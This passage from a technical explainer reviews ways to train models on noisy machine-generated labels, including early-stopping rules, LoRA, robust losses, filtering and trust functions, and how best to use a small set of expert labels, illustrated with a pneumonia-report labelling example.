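Here ŷ is the student's answer to training item i after pass t. The count falls at first, as the student learns shared patterns and its answers settle. When the student starts to fit wrong labels, this also changes its answers to other items, including correctly labelled ones, and the count rises again. Label Wave averages the count over the last few passes and picks the pass where this average reaches its first minimum.

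With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, a student stopped by Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy. Holding back 5% of the data for validation instead gave 80.3%, and holding back 30% gave 77.4%. In more than 40 settings, most of them image tasks, the version Label Wave selected was within one point of the best version in the same run.

A stopping rule can do no better than the best checkpoint in a training run. When Yuan and colleagues made 80% of the labels wrong, the best checkpoint reached 37.5% accuracy if the errors were random and 20.6% if they depended on the image. The Label Wave stopping rule came within about half a percentage point of both.

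Yuan and colleagues add that the method does not apply when very few labels are wrong, because the answers may never become unsettled. The same could happen with systematic errors, since a student that learns the "clear of" mistake along with the rest of the task might give steadier answers with every pass while its accuracy on expert labels falls. Short fine-tuning runs are also a problem, because three passes give only two counts of changed answers unless the developer compares answers more than once per pass.

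Baygorrea and Gomes tested another label-free signal in their MNIST experiments, the statistical complexity of the network's predictions. For a prediction p over N classes, it is

$$C(p) = \underbrace{\left(-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \times \underbrace{\frac{N}{N-1}\sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2}_{\text{distance from an even spread}}$$

Complexity is zero when the network is completely undecided and when it is completely certain. With ten classes, it is highest when the likeliest answer has a probability of about 0.76. The average over the training set rises and then falls during training, and the rule is to stop at the peak. These are the mean times, in passes, with randomly chosen wrong labels:

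| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Complexity peak | 10% of wrong labels memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 31.8 | 10.3 |

With up to 40% of labels wrong, the rule did about as well as established ones, including Label Wave. At 60% and above, it stopped far too late. It also did worse than the others when every wrong label was the next digit up, because the peak then came within the first two passes.

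In these runs, complexity peaked when average confidence reached about 0.6. The peaks may have come late because the network could become that confident only by memorising labels. A network that has learned the digits but memorised nothing gives the true digit a probability close to the share of correct labels, which is about 0.4 when 60% are wrong and 0.2 when 80% are.

The rule passed the test that the researchers had set in advance, losing 16 points less accuracy than the better of two simple alternatives. But those alternatives, training to the end and training until the loss levelled off, lost between 12 and 66 points, so stopping at many other early points would also have passed.

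### Adapters with little room to memorise

Instead of choosing when to stop, a developer can give the student less capacity to memorise. The most common way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which many teams already use to save memory. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a correction to each selected weight matrix, built from two much thinner matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA$$

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, B could have 8 columns and A could have 8 rows. Training then adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

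Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning of BERT on BANKING77, a set of short banking queries in 77 classes. They recorded the best test accuracy during training and the average over the last few passes:

| Wrong training labels | All weights: best | All weights: end | LoRA: best | LoRA: end |
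|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, random | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| 40%, concentrated on particular classes | 66.9% | 54.6% | 64.5% | 61.8% |

With random errors, ordinary fine-tuning lost 19.7 points after its peak, while LoRA lost only 4.4. With the concentrated errors, LoRA again lost less after its peak, but its peak was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA prevented much of the late decline but did not correct what the student had learned before then.

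This agrees with the evidence that memorising wrong labels takes many separate adjustments, whereas learning a pattern takes a few large ones. A low-rank correction has little capacity for thousands of exceptions but plenty for one rule about the phrase "clear of". *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) offers a theoretical account of the first half of this argument, the limit on memorising exceptions, and attributes the resistance to how pretrained features interact with the low-rank limit.

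Kim and colleagues found that the limited capacity of LoRA and similar methods also made them fit correct labels less well on a film-review task with 60% of labels wrong. To address this, they developed CleaR, which estimates how likely each label is to be right and lets doubtful items bypass the adapter more often. On the banking queries, CleaR raised LoRA's final accuracy from 77.5% to 83.5% with random errors and from 61.8% to 68.1% with concentrated ones. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) instead trains two adapters, one to learn the clean labels and the other to learn the wrong ones.

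### A loss that allows for guessing

A robust loss weakens the pull of labels that the student finds very unlikely. OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss does this by mixing in the student's own answer. Another approach is to assume that whoever supplied the label sometimes guessed. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, model the label that annotator i gives to an item with K possible classes as

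$$P(\tilde y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

and train on the negative logarithm of this probability. The number β is the annotator's expertise. At β = 1 the loss is the ordinary one, and at β = 0 the label is a pure guess and has no effect on the student.

Because every label has at least the probability of a lucky guess, the loss on a single item has an upper limit. Compared with ordinary training, the loss multiplies each label's pull on the student by

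$$w = \frac{\beta p}{\beta p + (1-\beta)/K}$$

where p is the probability that the student gives to the label in the file. This factor is close to zero when the student is sure that the label is wrong.

The 100 similar pneumonia reports, 20 of them mislabelled at random, show what difference this makes. A labeller with β = 0.6 is right 80% of the time, because half of its guesses are right too:

| Student's probability of "positive" | One mislabelled report: ordinary loss | One mislabelled report: mixture loss | All 100 reports: ordinary loss | All 100 reports: mixture loss |
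|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −30 | −18 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | −5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.21 | +10 | −1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | +19 | −0.02 |

(A negative sum pushes the probability up.)

Under the ordinary loss, the student settles at 0.8, where each mislabelled report still produces a large gradient on the features unique to it. The mixture loss moves the student on towards 1, where those gradients almost vanish and so cause little memorisation.

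Now suppose that all 100 reports say "clear of pneumonia" and the labeller marks them all positive. Both losses are then lowest at a probability of 1, which is the wrong answer. If the student starts out confident in the right answer, the mixture loss slows its move toward the wrong one but doesn't prevent it.

REALM learns β for each annotator during training. It needs no true labels, only a record of who labelled what. The researchers tested it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, a medium-sized language model reached 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers had chosen the 150 most and 150 least accurate workers, which favours a method that tells good annotators from bad ones. REALM brought no benefit on another dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

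Ghiasvand and colleagues also checked whether the advantage would survive longer training. They simulated three annotators, one right 90% of the time and two right only 10% of the time, and trained on five question-answering datasets for 200 steps and then for 1,000:

| Dataset | REALM's lead after 200 steps | REALM's lead after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
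| OpenBookQA (science) | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 12.3 points | 14.3 points |
| RiddleSense (riddles) | 3.1 points | 6.5 points |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 6.7 points | 1.0 point |

With the longer training, ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on ARC fell from 42.3% to 40.1%, while REALM's held steady or improved. This is consistent with the ordinary student memorising wrong labels. Both methods got worse on PubMedQA, which has only 450 training examples, so 1,000 steps meant about 140 passes over the data.

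REALM needs several annotators, which is a serious limit when the labels are generated. A single labeller has a single β, which doesn't identify the kinds of report it gets wrong. A developer could treat several rules or language models as the annotators, but models share many mistakes, and REALM could rate them as expert because they agree. When the simulated annotators' errors followed a fixed pattern, REALM's average lead with the largest model shrank from 17.3 points to 4.8.

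### Filtering by loss or confidence

Filtering removes doubtful labels before or during training. The most common method, small-loss selection, works because networks usually learn correct labels first. After a few passes through the data, the developer records the loss on every training item, fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, and treats items that fall under the curve with the lower average loss as probably correct. CleaR estimates label reliability this way.

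In the 100 reports, once the student's probability has settled at 0.8, a correct label has a loss of 0.22 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.61, so the two groups are easy to separate. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that the losses of clean and corrupted items separated fairly well when they randomised 30% of the labels, but overlapped more at 50%. In a simulation, long training also made the losses overlap, because a wrong label has a small loss once the model has memorised it. Small-loss selection therefore also depends on stopping training at the right time.

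A language model's confidence can replace the loss. Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had a model answer each training prompt several times, compared its answers with the target in the file, and asked it how sure it was that the target was right. They then discarded the half of the data with the lowest confidence. After they had corrupted 20% of the targets at random, filtering changed the accuracy of fine-tuned models as follows:

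| Task | GPT-3.5: all data | GPT-3.5: filtered | Llama 2: all data | Llama 2: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in articles (SQuAD) | 64.5% | 81.5% | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Reasoning about passages (DROP) | 56.8% | 71.7% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Sorting emails | 43.0% | 46.7% | 50.7% | 49.7% |

Chen and Mueller are both affiliated with Cleanlab, which sells tools for this purpose. The corrupted targets in the first two tasks were random sentences from the passage, which are easier to recognise as wrong than a labeller's plausible mistakes. The researchers also let the fine-tuned model rewrite some of the bad targets instead of discarding them, which raised accuracy further in all three tasks for both models.

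Neither loss nor confidence reliably identifies a systematic error. Suppose a student model has learned to give "clear of pneumonia" reports a 0.95 probability of being positive. The wrong label has a loss of only 0.05. If a few of these reports have the correct label, their loss is 3.0, so a filter that removes high-loss examples keeps the wrong labels and discards the correct ones.

The labeller's confidence doesn't help if it is confident in its mistakes. A rule-based program gives the same answer every time, and a language model's repeated answers may vary but share most of their errors. Lu and Smith gained little from correcting only the labels their labeller was least sure of.

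Small-loss selection can catch a systematic error only early in training, while a pretrained student's predictions still differ from the labeller's. If the student gives the correct answer, "negative", a probability of 0.6, the wrong label has a loss of 0.92 and may stand out. That loss falls as the student learns the mistake, which probably takes fewer passes over the data when the training set is larger.

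### When filtering removes the hard questions

A filter that keeps only confident labels also changes which items the student trains on. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this on mathematics questions. A small model answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. A larger model then trained on the questions where the small model's confidence exceeded a threshold.

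Raising the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate. The student also improved at first, but then got worse as the threshold rose further. By then, the average difficulty of the questions had dropped from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability had fallen from 10.8% to 4.3%. The small model had low confidence on hard questions, so the filter had removed them.

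To get these questions back, the researchers added a second stage. The student from the first stage, by now better than its labeller, answered the discarded questions several times. The researchers kept its consistent answers, added them to the first training set, and trained a fresh copy of the large model on everything:

| Student and test | All generated answers | Filtered answers | Hard questions restored |
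|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek 67B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek 67B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

The first filter accounts for most of the gain. The second stage added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and on the 500 MATH questions 0.6 points is three more correct answers. Shi and colleagues also report the best result over several thresholds, and a developer could not identify the best threshold without true answers.

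In the second stage, the filter can also let systematic errors through, because a student that imitated such an error in the first stage will consistently give the same wrong answer to the discarded questions. This may be less of a problem in mathematics than in radiology reports, because wrong calculations often lead to different answers.

### Learning when to trust the labeller

A filter needs examples of confident mistakes to learn to find them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a labeller's answer is correct from the labeller's internal activations at the answer's last token. These activations may contain signs of an error that aren't visible in the answer itself. They then fine-tune a larger student model on the answers with the highest predicted reliability.

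Their trust functions need true labels, though not necessarily for the target task. For general knowledge, the researchers trained a trust function on MMLU, a large labelled set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to five other multiple-choice tests. For mathematics, they trained on one labelled collection and filtered another. For chess, the labelled puzzles came from the same source as the unlabelled ones. The method became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

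Within each row of this table, all fine-tuned students trained on the same number of examples:

| Labeller, student and task | Random selection | Labeller's confidence | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B, general knowledge | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2 1B, OLMo2 13B, general knowledge | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
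| Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B, chess | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2 1B, OLMo2 13B, chess | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Selecting by the labeller's confidence was sometimes no better than selecting at random. The trust function beat both in all five rows and roughly matched true labels in several, but in the last row it closed only a fifth of the gap between random selection and true labels.

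Cleaner labels explain only part of the gains. In the Qwen3 chess experiment, about 95% of the selected labels were right. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced all of them with the dataset's own answers, accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 39.9% when training on other puzzles with true labels. The trust function had evidently picked puzzles that were good to learn from. These puzzles were easier than average, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because training on a random selection of equally easy puzzles gave only 35.9%.

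The study doesn't test whether students repeat fewer of their labeller's systematic errors. A trust function can learn to recognise a systematic error only if the labelled source data contains similar errors. For the pneumonia labeller, a set of questions about other diseases might be enough if some of them involve the wording "clear of". A rule-based labeller also has no internal activity for the function to use, so the function would have to rely on the text of the report.

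Choosing how much to keep takes labels from the target task itself. If a developer checks n labels above some threshold and finds a share r̂ of them wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

To be 95% confident that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, a developer must check about 150 of them, even if all of those turn out to be right. In one research example, the filtering threshold that met a 10% limit on wrong labels kept only 16.1% of the generated labels.

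### Which remedy for which error?

| Remedy | Kind of error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Random errors, and systematic ones that the student has not yet learned | Proof for clustered data by Li and colleagues; gains on raw image searches in Yilmaz and Heckel, with the stopping time chosen on correct labels |
| Label-free stopping rules | Random errors | Within one point of the best moment in over 40 settings in Yuan and colleagues; the complexity rule stopped too late above 40% wrong labels in Baygorrea and Gomes |
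| Low-rank adapters | Memorisation late in training | Much smaller losses after the peak in Kim and colleagues, but no higher peak with concentrated errors |
| Mixture loss (REALM) | Random errors, and annotators who are less reliable than others | A lead that grew with longer training on four of five datasets in Ghiasvand and colleagues |
| Small-loss selection | Random errors, before the student memorises them | Mostly separate losses with 30% of labels randomised in Li and colleagues; gains for adapters in Kim and colleagues |
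| Filtering by confidence or self-consistency | Random errors, and mistakes about which the labeller is unsure | Gains in five of six comparisons in Chen and Mueller; gains in mathematics until the filter removed hard questions in Shi and colleagues |
| Trust functions | Confident mistakes as well, if labelled data from a related task contains similar ones | Close to true labels in several tasks in Uzunoğlu and colleagues, with no direct test of imitation |

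## How much do a few expert labels help, and how should they be used?

Early stopping, robust losses and most filters work only with generated labels, so they can't supply the right answer where the labeller is consistently wrong. Expert labels can, even if there are only a few. A team that has, for example, 20 per class could use them in four ways:

- choose the stopping point and other settings with them, and train only on generated labels
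- train on them alone and ignore the generated labels
- mix them with the generated labels in a single training set
- train on the generated labels first and on the expert labels last

Published comparisons mostly favour the last option. For a long time, researchers studying generated labels usually chose the first, which tends to waste much of the experts' work.

### Validation or training?

Zhu and colleagues tested all four uses in *Weaker Than You Think*, on eight English datasets, four of them for classifying texts, two for classifying relations between names or things, and two for finding names. The training labels came mostly from simple rules, whose majority vote scored between 55% and 81% against the human labels. The students all started from the language model RoBERTa and learned from the rules' labels by one of five methods. The simplest was ordinary fine-tuning. L2R and MLC use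 clean validation items to choose which training labels to downweight or correct. BOND and COSINE train the student partly on its own predictions.

The first experiment varied only the validation labels. The measure was the gain over the rules themselves:

$$G = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{rules}}}{P_{\text{rules}}}$$

where P is accuracy or F1. A student at 77% with rules at 70% has a gain of 10%. With clean validation labels, all five methods beat the rules. With validation labels from the rules, they barely did, and choosing settings this way was no better than drawing them at random. This is what one would expect if students imitate the rules.

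The methods did not need many clean validation items. Performance usually levelled off at about 30 per class, or 200 sentences for finding names.

Training on those items usually worked better still. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the clean items alone and compared it with COSINE, one of the strongest methods, which used the same items for validation:

| Task | Clean items needed for direct training to overtake COSINE |
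|---|---|
| Classifying texts | about 10 per class on three datasets, about 20 on the fourth |
| Classifying relations | 10 to 20 per class |
| Finding names in CoNLL-2003 | 50 sentences, the smallest number tested |
| Finding names in OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

The 400 sentences amount to 0.3% of the OntoNotes sentences that COSINE trained on. On the classification tasks, COSINE usually did better when there were about five or fewer clean items per class.

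Direct training also needed no validation set. Zhu and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and trained for 6,000 steps. The loss usually stopped falling within 300 steps, but the extra steps did no harm. Long training is evidently much safer with a handful of correct labels than with many wrong ones.

### Expert labels last

In the fourth use, Zhu and colleagues trained students on the generated labels, using the clean items for validation, and then continued training on the clean items for another 6,000 steps. With 50 clean items per class, ordinary fine-tuning followed by this second step matched or beat COSINE and L2R on every task, even though those methods also got the second step and need far more computing time. The elaborate methods had therefore gained most of their advantage from how they used the clean items.

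With 50 clean items per class (or 500 sentences), the generated labels added little. The two-step recipe beat training on the clean items alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Generated labels help most when expert labels are very scarce.

Zhu and colleagues also tried mixing the clean and generated items, either by adding the clean items to the generated set or by filling half of every batch with clean items. The two-step recipe beat both methods in most cases, sometimes by a large margin.

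The pneumonia example suggests why training order matters. Suppose 5,000 generated labels include 400 "clear of pneumonia" reports marked positive, and 100 expert labels include eight such reports marked negative. If the two sets are mixed, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones by 50 to 1, and a student that fits them gives such reports a 98% probability of pneumonia. If the student trains on the expert labels last, no wrong labels contradict the eight right ones during that stage, and the other 92 expert labels help it retain the rest of the task.

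Zhu and colleagues also varied how many of the clean labels matched the labels from the rules. The second step worked best when about half matched and much worse when more than 70% did, because an item on which the expert and the labeller agree cannot correct a mistake and may reinforce one. If a labeller is right 92% of the time, about 92% of the labels in a random sample would match, so experts should spend part of their time on items that the labeller probably got wrong.

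Another experiment supports the idea that a pretrained student starts out right where its labeller is wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained three versions of RoBERTa on labels produced by rules, and scored them against both those labels and the true ones throughout training. The two versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words fitted the rules' labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat the rules' accuracy at any point in training. The original RoBERTa, which had far more pretraining, at first agreed better with the true labels than with the rules' labels, but its predictions later drifted towards the rules' labels.

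### What changes with language models as labellers?

Zhu and colleagues used mostly rule-based labellers and note that their results may not carry over to other kinds. More recent studies with language models each repeat only part of the comparison, but their results match on the main points.

The labeller's accuracy still limits the student's. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained students to find names in four datasets. Students trained on a language model's labels scored within about three F1 points of the language model, and 9 to 17 points below students trained on clean labels. Expert labels could therefore still improve accuracy substantially.

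The order of training also still matters. The developers of *khammoon* (2026), a program that splits Thai text into its smallest meaningful units, trained first on a language model's labels. They then continued either on human labels alone or on a mixture in which half the labels came from the language model. They repeated this after correcting the language model's labels once and twice. These are F1 scores on a development set:

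| Language model's labels | No second step | Human labels last | Half human, half generated last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.9772 | 0.9971 | 0.9928 |
| Corrected once | 0.9916 | 0.9970 | 0.9957 |
| Corrected twice | 0.9955 | 0.9974 | 0.9972 |

When training ended with the human labels, the quality of the earlier generated labels hardly mattered. Mixing the two kinds of labels worked as well only when the generated labels were nearly as good as the human ones. Better automatic labellers may therefore make the choice between mixing the labels and training on human labels last less important.

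A small model trained on well-chosen expert labels can also become more accurate than the language model. *DALL* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a small model quickly overtook the labeller, GPT-3.5. Those experiments used active learning, in which the small model helps select the items that experts label next. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so a current labeller would probably be harder to beat.

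### How many generated examples to mix in

Studies of mixing seem to disagree about the best share of generated data. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compare.

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied fact checking and question answering on eight datasets. They used GPT-3.5 to generate examples from passages, each either a claim with a verdict or a question with an answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on training sets of constant size, replacing a growing share of the human examples with generated ones. On almost all datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered performance only slightly, while replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones gave reliably better results than using none.

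They also estimated how many extra generated examples would be worth as much as 200 human ones. Dividing by 200 gives a break-even price, the most that a human example may cost, in units of one generated example, before generating more becomes the better buy:

| Dataset | Generated examples worth 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (question answering) | 6,006 | 30 |
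| WANLI (inference between sentences) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairytaleQA (question answering) | 36,901 | 185 |

The estimates come from a logarithmic curve fitted to the performance of student models trained only on generated data. The largest estimates are best read as a sign that generated data may never reach the same level. On FEVER, performance had already levelled off, so 200 more human examples added little.

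GPT-3.5 wrote both the texts and the labels, and its questions were longer than human ones and closer to the passage's wording. Some of the benefit of human examples may therefore come from more natural text rather than more accurate labels. The flat stretch up to 90% is also ambiguous. The total stayed constant, so the remaining tenth of human data might have done nearly as well alone.

Geromel and Cimiano (2026), in *Improving LLM-based event extraction with annotation guidelines*, ran the control that settles this for their task. Event extraction means finding the words that report an event, such as an attack, and the words that name its participants and circumstances (its arguments). OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the training texts with the help of detailed guidelines. The researchers gave a quarter, half or three quarters of the texts these labels in place of the human ones, and trained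 four existing systems on the result. They also trained each system on the remaining human-labelled texts alone. The table gives the change in F1 from adding the generated labels to those texts, as a range over systems (and over two datasets for event detection):

| Share with generated labels | Event detection | Arguments, exact match | Arguments, partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2.8 to −0.6 | −5.5 to −3.3 | −1.0 to +2.1 |
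| 50% | −5.5 to −2.4 | −12.8 to −9.0 | −2.1 to +1.8 |
| 75% | −10.4 to −4.7 | −22.0 to −13.9 | −1.0 to +4.7 |

Under exact matching, discarding the generated labels gave better results every time. Under partial matching, which also accepts an answer that lies inside the words the human marked, the generated labels helped in 6 of 12 cases. The guidelines had no rules on where an argument begins and ends. On one version of the main dataset, o3-mini's own F1 for arguments was about 32 with exact matching and 71 with partial matching. Systems trained only on its labels scored 33 to 44 with exact matching and 67 to 70 with partial matching, as would be expected if they had learned to place boundaries the way o3-mini does. Whether such labels are worth adding therefore depends on whether the application needs exact boundaries.

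In Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues (2019), in *Audio tagging with noisy labels and minimal supervision*, the order of training made the difference. The task was to assign tags such as "purr" or "bicycle bell" to sound clips. The researchers had 4,970 clips with labels checked by people and 19,815 clips from Flickr videos with labels from an existing classifier. The score runs up to 1 and rewards placing the right tags near the top of a ranked list:

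| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Generated labels only | 0.312 |
| Human-checked labels only | 0.542 |
| Both mixed together | 0.522 |
| Generated first, human-checked last | 0.546 |
| The same, with weights for each class in the first step | 0.561 |

Each class's weight was based on a comparison of the scores of the two students that were each trained on only one kind of label. Classes where the generated labels had worked relatively well counted for more in the first step. A developer who copies this should compute the weights on validation clips, not on the final test set.

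The gain of 0.004 from the plain two-step recipe is too small to mean much, especially because the researchers tuned the settings on part of the test set. Wrong labels are only one possible reason that mixing hurt performance. The test clips came from the same website as the human-checked ones, while the Flickr videos had poorer sound. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to this mismatch.

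The weakest evidence for a particular ratio is the finding that 80% generated data is best. In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues used BERT to grade trainee tutors' written answers. They trained it first on 51 human-graded answers, then added answers that GPT-4o had written and graded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the score rose from 0.744 to a peak of 0.774 with 200 generated answers. The researchers say this improvement was probably not statistically significant. They tried ten amounts of generated data at each of four settings for GPT-4o's randomness, and used the same 256 answers both to find the peak and to report its score. Because there were only 51 human answers, the 80% share also amounts to just 200 generated ones, which is little evidence about the best share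 for a project with thousands.

Having experts clean the training labels sometimes doesn't improve a model. In *Efficient and scalable training set generation for automated pollen monitoring* (Biricz, Magyar and colleagues, 2025), a program located pollen grains on microscope slides that each contained a single species, so the species labels were almost certain to be right. One student model trained on the program's output and another on a version that experts had cleaned. On slides from other sources, their average precision was 0.485 and 0.479 respectively, a difference within the margin of error. The generated labels had few important mistakes for experts to correct, and differences in staining and microscopes probably limited both models more than label errors did.

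### Estimating the labeller's errors

Expert labels can also show how a labeller errs, so that training can allow for its mistakes. Hedderich and Klakow did this with a noise layer, an extra step between the student's answer and the generated label:

$$p(\tilde y = j \mid x) = \sum_i \theta_{ij}\; p(y = i \mid x)$$

The student estimates the true class y. The layer uses the labeller's transition matrix θ to convert this estimate into a prediction of the generated label ỹ. Only predictions for items with generated labels pass through the layer. Expert-labelled items train the student directly, and the developer removes the layer after training.

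To get starting values, the researchers ran the labeller on the clean sample and counted:

$$\theta_{ij} = \frac{\text{clean items of class } i \text{ that the labeller calls } j}{\text{clean items of class } i}$$

Training then adjusts these values. The lists of names recognised only 26% of the words in people's names. Suppose the other 74% received the label "no name", and the student is 90% sure that a word is part of a person's name. Without the layer, a wrong "no name" label gives a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.3. With it, the predicted probability of that label is 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1, or about 0.77, so the loss is only 0.27 and the wrong label barely changes the student.

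When clean labels were scarce, the noise layer raised F1 by more than ten points over both training on the clean words alone and mixing clean and automatically labelled words without the layer. The layer needed good starting values, and it did much worse when it started from the assumption that the labeller was perfect. Its advantage shrank as the clean sample grew, and even with the layer, using too many automatically labelled words per pass lowered F1.

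### When one matrix is not enough

A single transition matrix assumes that errors fall at random within each class. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that the pneumonia labeller marks every true positive as positive, and one in ten negatives as well. For any group of similar reports, let s be the share marked positive and q the student's probability of pneumonia. The loss is lowest when

$$q + 0.1\,(1 - q) = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{s - 0.1}{0.9}$$

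If the errors are random, every group of negative reports has s = 0.1, so q = 0 and the student is right. If all the errors fall on "clear of pneumonia" reports, that group has s = 1, which the correction leaves unchanged at q = 1, so the student learns the mistake in full.

A matrix also fails when the labeller cannot distinguish two classes. The miscellaneous names missing from the lists, for example, mostly received the same label as ordinary words. No correction can recover a distinction that is absent from the generated labels, so the model can learn it only from the expert labels. A third problem is that error rates for rare classes are hard to estimate precisely. If the clean sample has ten items of a class and the labeller's true error rate on that class is 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

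For errors that depend on the input, the correction has to depend on it too. Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, give the example of the label "coconut", which may refer to a drink, a fruit or a tree, so how reliable it is can depend on the picture. They trained a second network to correct the labels of about 9 million images. It sees both the image and its generated labels, and learns from about 40,000 images with human-checked labels what to add or subtract. The student trains on the corrected labels, and on the human-checked ones where they exist. The table gives average precision for all labels pooled together and as a mean over 6,012 classes:

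| Last stage of training | All labels pooled | Mean over classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (generated labels only) | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| Human-checked and generated labels, mixed 1 to 9 | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| Human-checked labels only | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Corrected and human-checked labels | 87.7 | 62.4 |

Finishing training on only human-checked labels improved results on common classes but slightly lowered the mean over classes, because many classes had too few checked examples. The two-step recipe therefore needs enough expert labels for every class that matters. Correcting the generated labels improved both measures, and helped most for classes where 20% to 80% of them were wrong.

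This approach needs more expert labels than a matrix does. When Hedderich and Klakow adapted it to their name task, it did worse than the noise layer in the four settings with the fewest clean words and slightly better in the two with the most.

Merdjanovska and colleagues take a middle way, which corrects for one type of error at a time. A labeller can miss a name, mark a name where there is none, choose the wrong type of name, or mark the wrong boundaries. Their method looks at words where the student disagrees with the generated label. A threshold on the student's confidence, fitted during training, decides which of these words to leave out of the loss. One version considers only words labelled "no name", to catch missed names. Another considers only words labelled as names, to catch false alarms and wrong types. These are average F1 scores over three sets of language-model labels per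 dataset:

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Targets missed names | Targets wrong names | One threshold for all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (medicine) | 69.6 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| OntoNotes (mixed sources) | 58.7 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 62.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 62.4 |

The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points, using the best version for each dataset. On Wikigold, that version targets only false alarms (63.5). Always targeting missed names would have raised scores by about one point on three datasets and lowered the fourth by 0.2. Targeting wrong names would have lowered the score on OntoNotes by two points.

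The training uses no clean labels, but choosing the best version may require some. In 9 of the 12 sets of labels, the best version was the one that targeted the most common type of error. A developer can identify that type only by comparing some generated labels with expert ones, though a small sample may be enough. In one set for OntoNotes, 58% of the errors were missed names, and a sample with 50 errors would estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points.

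### Dividing 300 expert labels

Suppose a hospital can pay for 300 expert labels in the pneumonia task, and its labeller is right on 92% of reports. One reasonable division is this:

| Part | Reports | How the team selects them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 70 likely labeller mistakes, 30 at random | last step of training |
| Validation | 60 | at random | choosing between a few recipes |
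| Final test | 140 | at random | a single score at the end |

All reports on one patient should go into the same part. Fonseca and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping each uploader's clips together.

The 100 training reports correspond to 50 per class, the most that Zhu and colleagues used in their two-step recipe. In a random sample of 100, the experts would contradict the labeller on only about eight reports. To find more, the team can run a second labeller and select reports on which the two disagree. If the team selects 70 reports this way and 30 at random, and the first labeller is wrong on half of the 70, the set will contain about 37 corrections. Expert and labeller then agree on 63% of the training reports, below the 70% at which the second step began to lose much of its value. Two labellers can make the same mistake, so the team should also search for suspicious phrases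 such as "clear of".

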